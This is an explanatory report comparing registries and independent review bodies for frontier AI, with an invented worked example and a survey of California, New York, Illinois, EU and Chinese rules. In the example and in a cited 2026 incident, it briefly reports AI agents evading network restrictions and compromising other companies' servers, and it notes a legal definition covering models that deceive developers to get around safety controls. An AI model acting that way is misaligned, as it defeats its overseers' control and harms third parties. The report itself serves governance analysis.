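# Registries and review bodies for frontier AI: dividing record-keeping from independent review

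## What a registry does and what a review body does

Registries and review bodies are two kinds of institution for governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A registry is an official record, kept by a registrar, of who develops or deploys which systems, together with the documents they must file. A review body examines what a developer did or claimed and reaches its own finding. Older fields have long had both. Makers of medical devices and pesticides register their products with US federal agencies, and national audit offices examine governments' accounts. A government that wants to oversee frontier AI has to decide whether one organisation should do both jobs.

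### One model, from registration to finding

Dunmore, an invented company, has trained a model called Osprey 2. The training run exceeded the computing threshold in the California, New York and Illinois AI laws, and Dunmore earns more than $500 million a year, so those states would class it as a large frontier developer.

In March, before releasing Osprey 2, Dunmore registers the model. The form covers what Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would require every frontier developer to disclose: the computing power and data used in training, the number of parameters, the data sources, the tests the developer ran, and what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks. The registrar's staff check that every field has an answer, take a fee and issue a number. They do not assess whether the model is safe. Under Hadfield's proposal, a developer must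 disclose this information to the government in confidence and faces penalties for gaps and fraud, but it need not meet any standard or run any particular test to register.

Dunmore then files a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It copies the outline that Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch for a model of this type in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. The objective is a yearly chance below one in ten million that the model causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. Dunmore argues that Osprey 2 could not do serious harm even if it tried, because it fell short of certain dangerous capabilities in tests. Dunmore also commits to preparing a new case once further training uses more than a tenth of the computing power of the original run. Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such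 a case would be sufficient.

The registrar logs the document and passes it to a reviewer, who reruns the tests and tries harder than Dunmore's staff did to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. The reviewer confirms the test results but cannot derive the figure of one in ten million from them, and records this. A regulator reads the finding and allows the release with extra monitoring.

In August an agent running on Osprey 2 inside Dunmore's test environment gets past a network restriction and reaches another company's server. Dunmore files an incident report within the deadline. The registrar stamps the report and attaches it to the model's number. An investigator reads the logs, interviews engineers and learns that Dunmore continued training Osprey 2 in June, well past the one-tenth limit, without preparing a new safety case. The investigator also learns that an engineer flagged odd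 traffic in July and a manager classed it as minor. The investigator finds that Dunmore broke the terms of its own filing and ignored a warning. An enforcement officer fines the company, and Dunmore appeals.

### The eight functions

The story contains eight separate jobs, counting the one that happened offstage, when somebody decided what a safety case must contain.

| Function | Skill it needs | Relation to the developer |
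|---|---|---|
| Registering | Accurate administration, checks on identity | Routine, and the same for every company |
| Collecting filings | Record-keeping, secure storage, enough technical reading to spot a gap | Trusted with secrets, persistent about missing documents |
| Collecting fees | Accounting | A fixed rate, with no bargaining |
| Setting standards | Technical and legal drafting | Consults developers without needing their consent |
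| Testing claims | AI evaluation, security, specialist knowledge of fields such as biology | Close access, no stake in the result |
| Investigating conduct | Forensic work on logs, interviewing | Able to compel answers and protect witnesses |
| Enforcing | Legal judgement, a sense of proportion | No need of the developer's goodwill |
| Hearing appeals | Adjudication | As far from the enforcer as from the developer |

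A registrar succeeds when filings arrive complete and on time, so it has good reason to stay on good terms with developers. Hadfield also wants the burden of disclosure kept light. Staying on good terms is risky for a reviewer, who must be free to reach findings the developer will dislike. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers currently take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, and that an evaluator who wants to see the next model has to remain cooperative, which puts pressure on it to soften or omit findings. The two jobs also need different staff. Brundage and colleagues put the specialised workforce for frontier safety evaluation at perhaps a few hundred full-time people, most of them in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. A registry can fill most of its posts without competing for them.

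The roles of registries and review bodies are less cleanly separated than they appear in the table. Hadfield wants a registry with enough expertise to follow where the technology is going, and hopes that later regulatory agencies will grow out of it. She would also require commercial buyers to check that a model has a valid registration, so that suspending the registration would quickly halt the model's use. This would give the registrar a powerful enforcement tool, and a legislature would have to decide whether the registrar may suspend a registration on its own judgement or only after a reviewer's finding.

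Registration also differs from licensing, which makes permission depend on passing a test. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023) treats disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as four separate regimes. It says licensing needs a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and standards for evaluation before release, which would take months or years to establish. But it finds many of the same difficulties in the other three regimes.

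Standards are the weak point for testing too. Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that are detailed enough to use. A reviewer who has to pass or fail Osprey 2 without such criteria is both setting the standard and applying it, even though these look like separate functions in a statute.

### Claims and conduct

A claim is a developer's statement about a system's safety or the developer's own compliance, while conduct is what the developer's people did. In March, Dunmore claimed that Osprey 2 lacked certain capabilities. Dunmore's conduct included the extra training in June and the manager's response in July.

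Brundage and colleagues also distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim or commitment is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of systems and of the organisations that run them. They observe that outsiders have done little verification, partly because companies have rarely made claims specific enough to verify. A registrar can help, without judging the claims, by returning any filing that omits the model version, the test conditions or the threshold. The industry accepts outside checks in principle, at least in suitable cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm developers' safety claims in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025).

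When a reviewer tests a claim about a model, a second reviewer with the same access can repeat the test later, provided the developer has kept that version. Investigating conduct means reconstructing what people knew on a particular day, from logs that someone may have overwritten and from witnesses with jobs to protect. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident between May and July 2026 in which agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, and an investigator could not establish whether they should have grasped it sooner by rerunning tests on the model.

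A company can behave badly and still make a sound claim, as Dunmore did, or act carefully and make a claim that turns out false. For that reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge the decision rather than the outcome, by checking whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone. They warn that judging by outcomes produces surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sick. A record makes a company answerable, they add, because someone can demand an explanation, but accountability requires that the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. Dunmore's safety case recorded the one-tenth limit, so the investigator could compare the June training with it. But the breach came to light only through the logs and interviews, and Dunmore faced no penalty until an enforcement officer imposed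 a fine.

### Structural and internal separation

A legislature can keep functions apart through structural separation, which puts them in different organisations with their own heads and budgets, or through internal separation, which leaves them in one organisation under different staff and reporting lines.

American agencies have mostly used internal separation. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, described this arrangement in *The Split-Enforcement Model for Agency Adjudication* (1986). Barriers inside the agency shield the employees who judge from those who investigate and prosecute, but both groups ultimately report to one head, who is responsible for all their work. ACUS thought this had on the whole worked satisfactorily when combined with the legal protections of the judges who preside over agency hearings. The arrangement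 is most vulnerable at the head. If the head of a combined AI agency has promised a minister a full register by the end of the year, and Dunmore is slow to file because it resents a reviewer, the head has to deal with both the registrar's problem and the reviewer's.

Structural separation is rarer. Johnson's *The Split-Enforcement Model* examines the American experience with it in workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, part of the Department of Labor, sets standards, inspects workplaces and enforces the rules, while the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent agency that Congress created in 1970, hears appeals. A split between a registry and a review body is different because it separates collecting filings from testing them. Readers therefore learn little from hearing that an agency is separate unless they also know which functions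 are divided.

### Four parts of independence

Neither kind of separation guarantees an independent reviewer. National audit offices have worked on this problem for decades because they examine the governments that fund them. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), issued by their international association, INTOSAI, sets out eight principles for these offices, also called supreme audit institutions (SAIs). Much of the principles' content can be summarized as four things an outsider can check.

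**Appointment** covers who chooses the head of the review body, for how long, and who can remove that person. INTOSAI calls for long, fixed terms and an appointment process independent of the executive. For a private auditor, appointment covers who hires the auditor and who can dismiss it. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

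**Money** covers who sets the budget and who can cut it. INTOSAI holds that the executive should not control an audit office's resources, and that the office should be able to appeal directly to the legislature if they are insufficient. For private auditors, the usual measure is the share of annual fees that comes from one client, with a warning threshold of 10 or 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors of frontier AI may find it difficult to stay below that threshold because there are so few developers to audit, though a firm that also has other clients could find it easier.

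**Access to evidence** covers what the reviewer has a right to see. Audit offices should have legal powers to obtain documents. In AI, the evidence also includes a model's internals, training records and interviews with staff, and most reviewers have no legal power to obtain it. Brundage and colleagues propose a substitute from financial auditing called adverse inference. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor counts the refusal against it.

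**Freedom to publish** concerns who decides what a report says and when it comes out. Full publication is harder for AI reviews than for audits of public accounts, since some details would help an attacker or a competitor. As a partial solution, METR, a non-profit evaluator, read the unredacted version of one developer's safety document and stated publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. More often, Brundage and colleagues report, confidential contracts set the terms, and outsiders sometimes do not learn who the evaluator was.

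Assessors turn these four parts into scores. PEFA, an international programme that grades public financial management, gives audit offices a mark from A to D. To earn even a C, an office must be independent of the executive in appointments and in spending its budget, but independence in publicising reports is required only for an A. The World Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions Independence Index* (2021) measures similar features with ten indicators.

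A statute may not be enough to make a review body independent. OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* reports a 2023 survey of 166 audit offices. Of these, 74 per cent had to submit their budgets through the finance ministry, and only 41 per cent had full control over spending once they received the money. Fewer than half reported full access to information, down from 70 per cent in 2017. Fourteen per cent had no freedom to publish, and a tenth of the heads complained of undue interference. In a smaller questionnaire to 50 offices, 43 per cent of the responses about what undermined independence concerned informal factors, such as unwritten norms and political relationships, and the rest concerned the law. The offices reported on themselves, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, the designer of a review body would want each of the four parts scored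 twice, once from the statute and once from practice.

An AI reviewer also needs independence from more parties than an audit office, which mainly needs it from the government. Osprey 2's reviewer needs independence from Dunmore, which controls access to the model, and from a government that may want Dunmore to succeed. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments depend on companies they regulate for government operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. A public review body could score well on all four parts for independence from the developer while scoring badly for independence from the ministry.

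### Two arrangements called "single payer"

Funding proposals often borrow the term "single payer", meaning one body that collects all the money for a system and makes all the payments from it. The term describes two arrangements that address different conflicts of interest.

In single-payer health insurance, the payer collects contributions and pays hospitals and doctors. Someone has to check that the treatment they bill for took place and was necessary. Hospitals gain from inflated bills, but the payer saves money whenever a reviewer rejects a bill, even an honest one, so a reviewer under the payer's control may lean towards refusal. South Korea assigns payment and review to separate agencies.

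In auditing, the single payer is a central pool. Companies contribute to the pool, and its manager pays the auditors, so no auditor is paid directly by the company it examines. Auditors paid directly have a conflict of interest, because wanting repeat business gives them a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as a case where competition for clients' contracts led to rubber-stamping. The alternatives they list include pools run by a regulator, levies on the industry, and payment by insurers or business customers. They found little evidence on how well any of these work and recommend none of them yet.

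Osprey 2 fits the auditing arrangement. Dunmore pays the registrar a fee, which the registrar could pass on to the reviewer. Nobody reimburses Dunmore for a safety case, so no payer saves money by rejecting one. Health insurance is relevant to AI for a different reason: it raises the question of whether the body that holds a system's money and records should also judge the people who file with it. A pool determines only who pays the reviewer. If Dunmore still picks its own reviewer, it can reward a lenient one by hiring it again, even if the pool pays.

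## Who keeps the records and who reviews under present AI laws

A company like Dunmore deals with different offices in each place where it does business. As of December 2026, California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act covers the same companies, as do China's rules on AI services offered to the public. All five governments require developers to send documents to a public office, but their arrangements for checking the contents differ widely. None of the three states yet requires developers to have an outside audit, though Illinois will from 2028. In the EU and China, the body that receives the filings can also examine the models.

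The state laws began with disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Disclosure gives a registrar work from the first day, but a reviewer has work only if a law requires someone to check the disclosures or a developer chooses to hire a reviewer.

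### California

California spreads the work over several offices, none of which keeps a register of developers. Its main law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on large frontier developers such as Dunmore. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations, none of which is registration. The state would learn that a company had just become a large frontier developer from the company's first filing or from the news.

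Developers publish much of what they must produce on their own websites. A large frontier developer publishes a safety framework there that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and reviews the framework at least once a year. It also publishes a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

Large frontier developers send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do this every three months, unless they have set another reasonable schedule in writing. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovery, or disclose them within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report possible incidents to the office, according to a summary of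 the law from the Governor of California (2025).

Dunmore's August incident might not have qualified as a critical safety incident under California law. National Law Review summarises the definition as covering unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Osprey 2's agent reached another company's server but hurt nobody. California would have been entitled to a report only if the agent had also deceived Dunmore to get around safety controls.

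The Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or that makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Private citizens cannot sue, except employees with safety duties who suffer retaliation for raising concerns. The Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year. The law does not require anyone to test whether a developer's risk summary is accurate, so the Attorney General would probably learn of a false one from a whistleblower or after an accident.

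In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate reviewers but do not require developers to use one. Both assign this regulation to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's own administration.

The first law, AB 1405, creates a register of auditors, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. The agency will charge an annual fee, issue each auditor a number, publish the auditor's details and take reports of misconduct from the public. It can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General. It passes concerns about licensed accountants to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The agency therefore both registers and investigates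 auditors, but does neither for developers.

A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures whether Osprey 2 can help someone build a weapon may not be conducting a covered audit, so it may not appear in the register.

The second law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditor, the independent verification organisation. The agency may designate an auditor as one if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the methods for doing so. The agency must write criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or ending it, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Grounds for suspension include false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. The statute's independence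 rules allow auditors to take payment from the companies they assess.

Neither law requires an audit. SB 813 states that it does not require anyone to hire a verification organisation or undergo a covered audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. A California State Senate release from the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Developers have a modest incentive to get an audit, because if someone sues over harm from a model, the audit is relevant to the case but does not settle it.

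Earlier drafts were stronger on this point and put the reviewers under different offices. In the first version described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated the private bodies, and a developer whose model was certified by one of them would have been presumed in court to have taken reasonable care. A later version gave the task of designation to a new AI standards and safety commission. Legislators finally gave it to an existing agency and dropped the presumption, which leaves a developer with less reason to pay for a review.

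Neither law does much to bring a reviewer's findings to the state. According to Mondaq's account of the two laws, an auditor registered under AB 1405 gives its report to the company it audited and must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years. A verification organisation reports annually to the agency and the legislature, but the report only has to cover its standards, its methods, and changes to its governance, funding and application details. If an auditor found that Dunmore had ignored its own framework, SB 813 would not require the auditor to tell the Attorney General.

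*Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, brings the deadline for the designation criteria forward from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for the auditor register from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The order cannot change the statutory date on which unregistered auditing becomes illegal, so auditors may be able to register for about a year before they have to.

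The order also asked for recommendations on four further steps:

- placing verification organisations on site at large frontier developers
- having them verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a shutdown mechanism for frontier models
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover losses of control like those of summer 2026

The Government Operations Agency published its answer in November. According to an Anadolu Agency report carried by UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organisations would turn state safety standards into testing procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. State officials could order an immediate halt to a dangerous model, subject to later court review, and the Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each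 order. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, and that the deadline for incident reports would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists Hadfield, whose registration scheme Dunmore followed in the earlier example, among the four outside experts who advised on the report.

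These proposals would make review compulsory and give the office that collects incident reports an investigative role, but they have no legal force. Legislators could introduce bills only from 7 December, and Newsom is about to hand over to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. In the week of the announcement, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, seeking to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A court may therefore examine a frontier developer's conduct before any designated verification organisation does.

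### New York

New York has concentrated the work in one new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will implement the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large frontier developers must register with DIGIT through an online portal by that date. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, they must then file a disclosure statement at least every other year and an assessment of catastrophic risks every quarter, pay a charge imposed on regulated companies, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT.

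DIGIT will also publish an annual report that summarises the incidents, comments on the safety of frontier models and recommends changes to the law. To comment on safety, its staff will have to assess what developers have sent them, so the registrar will do a small part of the reviewer's job, although the act does not require DIGIT to approve or reject a model before release.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that the new oversight office would sit within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, and that the Attorney General could bring civil actions against developers. Hochul has since presented DIGIT as having a broader role. *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, a July 2026 release carried by EIN Presswire, describes a central authority for digital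 safety whose first task is to regulate frontier developers. The department still plays a part in staffing, since WRFA reports that its technology and cybersecurity specialists were working on the act before DIGIT had its own employees. The governor chooses the department's head with the state senate's consent, so DIGIT is part of the executive and has little structural independence from it.

The office is also very new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on 21 September that Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company, would join as deputy director. Registration was due to open in November. An office can build a register with a few administrators and borrowed staff, but it would struggle to examine quarterly risk assessments from every leading developer with the same staff.

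Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers reports that the state may also take action against a company that fails to register, but a spokesperson would not explain how.

In November 2026 Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), to evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review the safety frameworks that companies submit. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* puts the centre's research staff at 80 and names Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech as a co-chair. The plan has grown since January, when the first announcement, carried in EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, emphasised foundational research, technical standards and training.

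The centre's initial funding does not appear to depend on the developers it will examine. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP, gave $30 million, and SUNY added $25 million in research capital. Secunda also chairs the board of Empire AI, a research computing consortium whose machines the centre will use for its evaluations, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. Anyone assessing the centre's independence would want to know who the other donors are and how it plans to fund itself after the first $55 million runs out.

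Access to evidence is a harder problem. Developers must publish their frameworks, so the centre can read and criticise those without DIGIT's help. Quarterly risk assessments and incident reports go to DIGIT, which may pass them to other government authorities. How much the centre learns could depend on whether a university centre counts as such an authority and whether DIGIT chooses to share. The duties listed in WRFA do not include giving the centre access to a model before release. If Dunmore refused to let the centre's researchers test Osprey 2, they would have to use the public version or ask DIGIT to press the company.

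The phrase "works with DIGIT" could describe an adviser whose reports go into the regulator's files, or a reviewer that publishes its own conclusions. Governor Hochul calls the centre independent, and its funding gives it some independence from developers. Its independence from the state is more doubtful, because the governor launched it, a state university houses it and a state office controls part of its evidence. A written agreement could settle much of this by guaranteeing the centre access to DIGIT's filings and the right to publish findings the governor dislikes.

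### Illinois

Of the three states, Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside review. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its registration requirement starts a year before its review requirement.

The registrar is the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it keeps a current disclosure statement on file with the agency and pays the required fees. According to National Law Review's summary of the act, the statement covers the developer's corporate identity, business locations in Illinois, certain ownership details and contacts for regulators. These are all facts about the company, whereas Hadfield's proposed registry would hold technical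 information about each model.

A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or within 90 days of becoming a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. It assesses the company's internal controls and whether the company has substantially complied with the act. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company posts a high-level summary and a redacted version, and sends both to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

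This kind of audit focuses on the developer's conduct. The act requires a developer to follow its own published framework, so if Dunmore's framework had required a new safety case after extra training, an auditor could have checked the June run against that rule. But the auditor might have arrived months later, and could have found that Dunmore followed its procedures without establishing that Osprey 2 was safe. Illinois officials will also receive only the redacted report, whereas the November proposals in California would give regulators everything the reviewer found.

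Developers must report an incident to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell the appropriate authorities within 24 hours. Because both offices receive the incident report, the enforcer does not have to wait for the registrar to pass it on.

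The Attorney General has exclusive authority to enforce the act, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the emergency management agency can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or correct false information, and it can recover unpaid fees. A year of default would cost $365,000, less than a thousandth of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. The ban on operating without a current statement is a more serious threat, provided that the Attorney General is willing to go to court over a missing statement.

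Once all three state laws apply in full, one serious incident could require Dunmore to notify four offices: the emergency agencies of California and Illinois, the Illinois Attorney General and DIGIT. Dunmore would have 15 days to notify the California agency and 72 hours to notify the other three offices. The federal government may still disrupt these arrangements. Spangler notes that a presidential order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws.

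### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the main work on frontier models to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's AI Office does most of it. There are separate records for two kinds of product.

The first record is a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. Providers register their systems, the Commission maintains the database, and national authorities supervise most providers. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The database therefore has little effect so far on how the EU oversees frontier developers.

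The second record covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, including the most capable ones. The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and it must publish a list of the models in the class. As registrar, the Commission must therefore assess some models before listing them.

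The developer must evaluate its model, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must also keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also give the office a safety report on each such model by the time they put it on the market.

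The EU, unlike the three American states, expressly empowers its own officials to test a frontier model. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents it has obtained are insufficient or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model through an interface or access to the source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

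An outside scientific panel assists the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation. It cannot fine a developer or order a model off the market. The act requires the panel's members to be independent of AI providers, but the Commission selects them, and it also runs the registry and makes the final decisions.

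The Commission also enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Court of Justice of the EU hears appeals against fines, which is the only function the act places fully outside the Commission. Within the Commission, the AI Office handles notifications, incident reports and evaluations, and it also has the job of encouraging AI development in Europe.

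### China

China combines registration with assessment before release. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), controls online content and data. In 2023, it and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. Under Article 17, providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

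The filing rules date from 2022 and resemble ordinary registration. A provider submits details of its service and algorithm, along with a self-assessment report, within ten working days of launch. If the documents are complete, the authority issues a number within thirty working days. For generative AI, the CAC has added a more demanding process. The provider first assesses its model, by itself or with a hired firm. A provincial office of the CAC then checks the application and tests the service, and the national office makes the final decision. Providers wait for approval before launching a public service covered by the rule, so in practice the filing works much like a licence.

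The assessment also covers different risks from an American safety framework. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to show that at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample were acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, and others concern discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. A good result would be little evidence of whether agents running on the model could break out of a test environment.

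The Interim Measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. If Dunmore had been a Chinese company and had let only its own research staff use Osprey 2, it would not have needed to file under the Measures, whereas California would have expected summaries of the risks from that internal use.

A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The CAC and other ministries can inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. They punish violations under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws do not cover the conduct, the regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. The CAC can also revoke an algorithm filing that a provider obtained with false documents, so the official who considers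 revocation may work for the same office that accepted the filing and judged the assessment adequate.

### Functions by jurisdiction

The table gives the position in December 2026 for frontier models, including duties that start later.

| Jurisdiction | Who registers | Who receives incident reports | Who reviews | Who enforces, and main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No register of developers. The Government Operations Agency will register auditors (register due 1 December 2027) | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Auditors or verification organisations, only if a developer chooses to hire one | Attorney General: up to $1 million per violation |
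| New York | DIGIT, by 1 January 2027 | DIGIT, within 72 hours | DIGIT comments on safety each year. The Binghamton centre tests systems and helps to review frameworks | Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, from 1 January 2027 | The same agency and the Attorney General, within 72 hours | Private auditors that developers must hire every year from 2028 | Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million. The agency can charge $1,000 a day for disclosure failures |
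| European Union | European Commission, on notification within two weeks | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate, without undue delay | AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints. The scientific panel can send alerts | European Commission: up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | Cyberspace Administration, before public release | Relevant authorities, including the Cyberspace Administration | The provider assesses itself, and the Cyberspace Administration checks and tests | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries: warnings, suspension, and penalties under other laws |

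## Deciding between one body and two

In New York, large frontier developers deal with a single new office, while Illinois divides the work among an emergency agency, an Attorney General and private auditors. Economists have studied such choices since the early 1990s, usually for schools, utilities or ministries. Three papers contain the main arguments for separation. Each relies on a different mechanism, so an argument that supports having two sets of staff may not justify creating two organisations.

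### Work that is hard to measure

A registrar's work is much easier to measure than a reviewer's. Anyone can count the filings received, the filings overdue and the days it took to issue a registration number. But if an examiner finds nothing wrong with Osprey 2, the report looks the same whether the model is safe or the examiner missed something. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when one person has both kinds of task.

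Their model has a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. The agent divides effort among several tasks, and the principal sees only a noisy signal of the effort spent on each. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a commission on each signal. Because the agent dislikes risk, the principal has to offer extra compensation when pay depends partly on luck. The principal wants the efforts and commissions that maximise

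B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here t is the list of efforts, B(t) is their benefit to the principal and C(t) is their cost to the agent. The last term is the cost of risk, which rises with the agent's dislike of risk (r), the commissions (α) and the variance of the measurement errors (Σ). The principal cannot order the best efforts, because the agent will choose the efforts that maximize expected pay minus C(t).

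The crowding out follows from the further assumption that how tiring the work is depends only on the total attention the agent gives to all the tasks, not on how that attention is divided. The agent therefore spends each hour on whichever task pays most. If the principal pays a commission on the measurable task and cannot pay one on the other, the agent's time goes to the measurable task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can then be a flat wage, even though part of the work can be measured well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes for the same person's time.

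Their main example is teachers' pay. Critics of bonuses for test scores feared that teachers would drill students in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography students answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

In a second version of the model, the principal also designs the jobs, dividing many small tasks between two identical agents. Each task should go to only one agent, because if they shared it, both would bear some of the risk in measuring it. The principal should also sort the tasks by how hard they are to measure. For each task, Holmstrom and Milgrom divide the noise in the signal by the square of the signal's response to effort, and then by the attention the task requires. Tasks above a cut-off, which are harder to measure, go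 to one agent, and the rest go to the other. The agent with the easily measured tasks has stronger incentives, through higher commissions, and works harder than the other agent.

On this reasoning, the person who counts Dunmore's filings should not also test Osprey 2. But the result concerns jobs, and one organisation can contain both, so it supports internal separation as much as two separate bodies. Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to group tasks, since the quality and quantity of work are not always separable. A registrar who returns a filing because its test conditions are vague is already making a small judgement about quality, which slows the count.

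### Agencies with several missions

In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) argues that civil servants rarely earn commissions because an agency usually has several goals, some of which nobody can measure, and often has no rival to compare it with. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and a bonus scheme would have to define a reasonable cost numerically. Officials respond more to career concerns, such as the prospect of promotion, re-election or a job in the private sector.

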